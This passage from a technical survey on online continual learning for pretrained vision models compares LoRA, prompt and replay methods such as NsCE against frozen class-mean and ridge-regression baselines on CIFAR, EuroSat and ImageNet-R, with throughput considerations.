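| Online-LoRA | Newest low-rank pair, head | Importance penalty, stores no class means | Yes |
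| CL-LoRA | One shared matrix per early block, a pair per task | Penalty, separate means per task | No |
| Drift compensation | One set of low-rank weights, head | Linear map for means and covariances | No |
| Anchored prompt | One shared prompt, head | Penalty on the prompt's effect | No |

### Learning at the speed of the stream

All this extra work takes time, and a stream may not wait. In their study of ignorance and myopia, which includes the shuffled streams described earlier, Wang and colleagues call the number of images a learner can train on per second its throughput, $v_m$. If the stream delivers $v_s$ images per second for a time $\Delta_t$, the learner can use only $\min(v_s, v_m)\,\Delta_t$ of them and must discard the rest. Their upper bound on the total risk over T tasks contains the terms

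$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\lambda K^2}{\min(v_s, v_m)\,\Delta_t} \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\Vert\, Q_{t-1})}{\lambda}$$

where K is the largest possible loss, λ is a positive constant and $Q_t$ is the distribution of the weights after task t. The first term grows when a slow learner discards images, and the second grows when the weights change a lot between tasks. The bound adds up the risks of separate tasks, so it can't describe the cost of confusing classes from different tasks.

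In a single pass over shuffled CIFAR-10, replay, contrastive learning and distillation all raised accuracy but slowed training, and spending the same time on extra plain gradient steps for each batch did about as well. The study's proposed method, NsCE, therefore uses its buffer rarely and selectively. During replay it finds pairs of classes that the network often confuses and trains the network to separate just those pairs. It also discourages the head from relying on a few features and pushes the features of different classes apart. The scores below are accuracies averaged over the course of a single pass, starting from a pretrained transformer. EuroSat contains ten classes of satellite photographs, which look quite unlike the pretraining images.

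| Dataset | Stored images, frequency of use | ER | NsCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100, every 100 steps | 82.6% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500, every 10 steps | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| EuroSat | 100, every 100 steps | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| EuroSat | 500, every 10 steps | 84.0% | 86.3% |

With little replay, ER scored 24 points lower on EuroSat than on CIFAR-10, but with more replay it scored only 7 points lower. Both datasets have ten classes, so the number of competing classes can't explain the gap. The pretrained network could apparently learn to classify satellite images only if it trained on old and new classes together often enough. Targeted replay alone raised ER's score on EuroSat to 72.4%, which accounts for most of NsCE's gain there, without NsCE's other two components.

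Wang and colleagues also found that, with a suitable pretrained network, they could often freeze the entire backbone, which raised throughput without lowering accuracy.

### Does adaptation beat plain class means?

Scores from different studies can differ because of the pretrained weights or the image preprocessing, so the comparison below is rough. All the scores are for class-incremental learning.

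| Method | Passes | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen class means, Zhou and colleagues | 1 | 81.3% | 54.6% |
| Frozen class means, contrastive-prompt study | 1 | 66.8% | 45.4% |
| Online-LoRA | 1 | 49.4% | 48.2% |
| Contrastive prompts | 1 | 71.2% | 46.8% |
| SinglePrompt, blurred tasks | 1 | 87.5% | 58.9% |
| Aper with adapters | 20 on the first task | 85.2% | 64.3% |
| Frozen ridge regression, McDonnell and colleagues | 1 | 87.0% | – |

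The main comparisons for Online-LoRA don't include frozen class means. On CIFAR-100 it scored 17 points below even the weaker of the two class-mean results, although it trained on every image. The contrastive prompts beat their own baseline by 4 points, but this is weak evidence for prompts because that baseline is about 14 points below the class-mean score that Zhou and colleagues got from the same type of transformer, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

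SinglePrompt provides the strongest single-pass evidence for adaptation, beating the better class-mean score by about 6 points on CIFAR-100 and 4 on ImageNet-R. However, its published comparison has no class-mean or ridge baseline. Its only frozen-feature baseline is a linear head trained on the stream, which scored 23.1% on CIFAR-100 because gradient training ruined the head. With fully separate tasks, SinglePrompt reached 86.9%, no better than ridge regression on frozen features (87.0%) and below ridge regression on random projections (89.0%).

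The frozen classifiers also need less computation, only one forward pass per image. SinglePrompt needs a forward and a backward pass, about three times the work. Training the contrastive prompts takes about five times the work of a frozen classifier, including one pass to compute the key's target and another to update the class mean, and they need two forward passes for every test image. If the stream delivers images as fast as a frozen backbone can process them, a learner that does five times the work can train on only one image in five. Adaptive methods also need a learning rate, a prompt length or rank, and a choice of layers. Class means need none of these, and ridge regression needs only its penalty strength.

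For a stream of everyday photographs, adaptation adds little beyond what a better classifier on frozen features already provides. It is more worthwhile when the images look different from the pretraining data and the learner can revisit its first task, as on ImageNet-R, where it gained 10 points. Even there, Aper's adapters reached at most 64.3%, while joint fine-tuning in the Online-LoRA study reached 76.8%.
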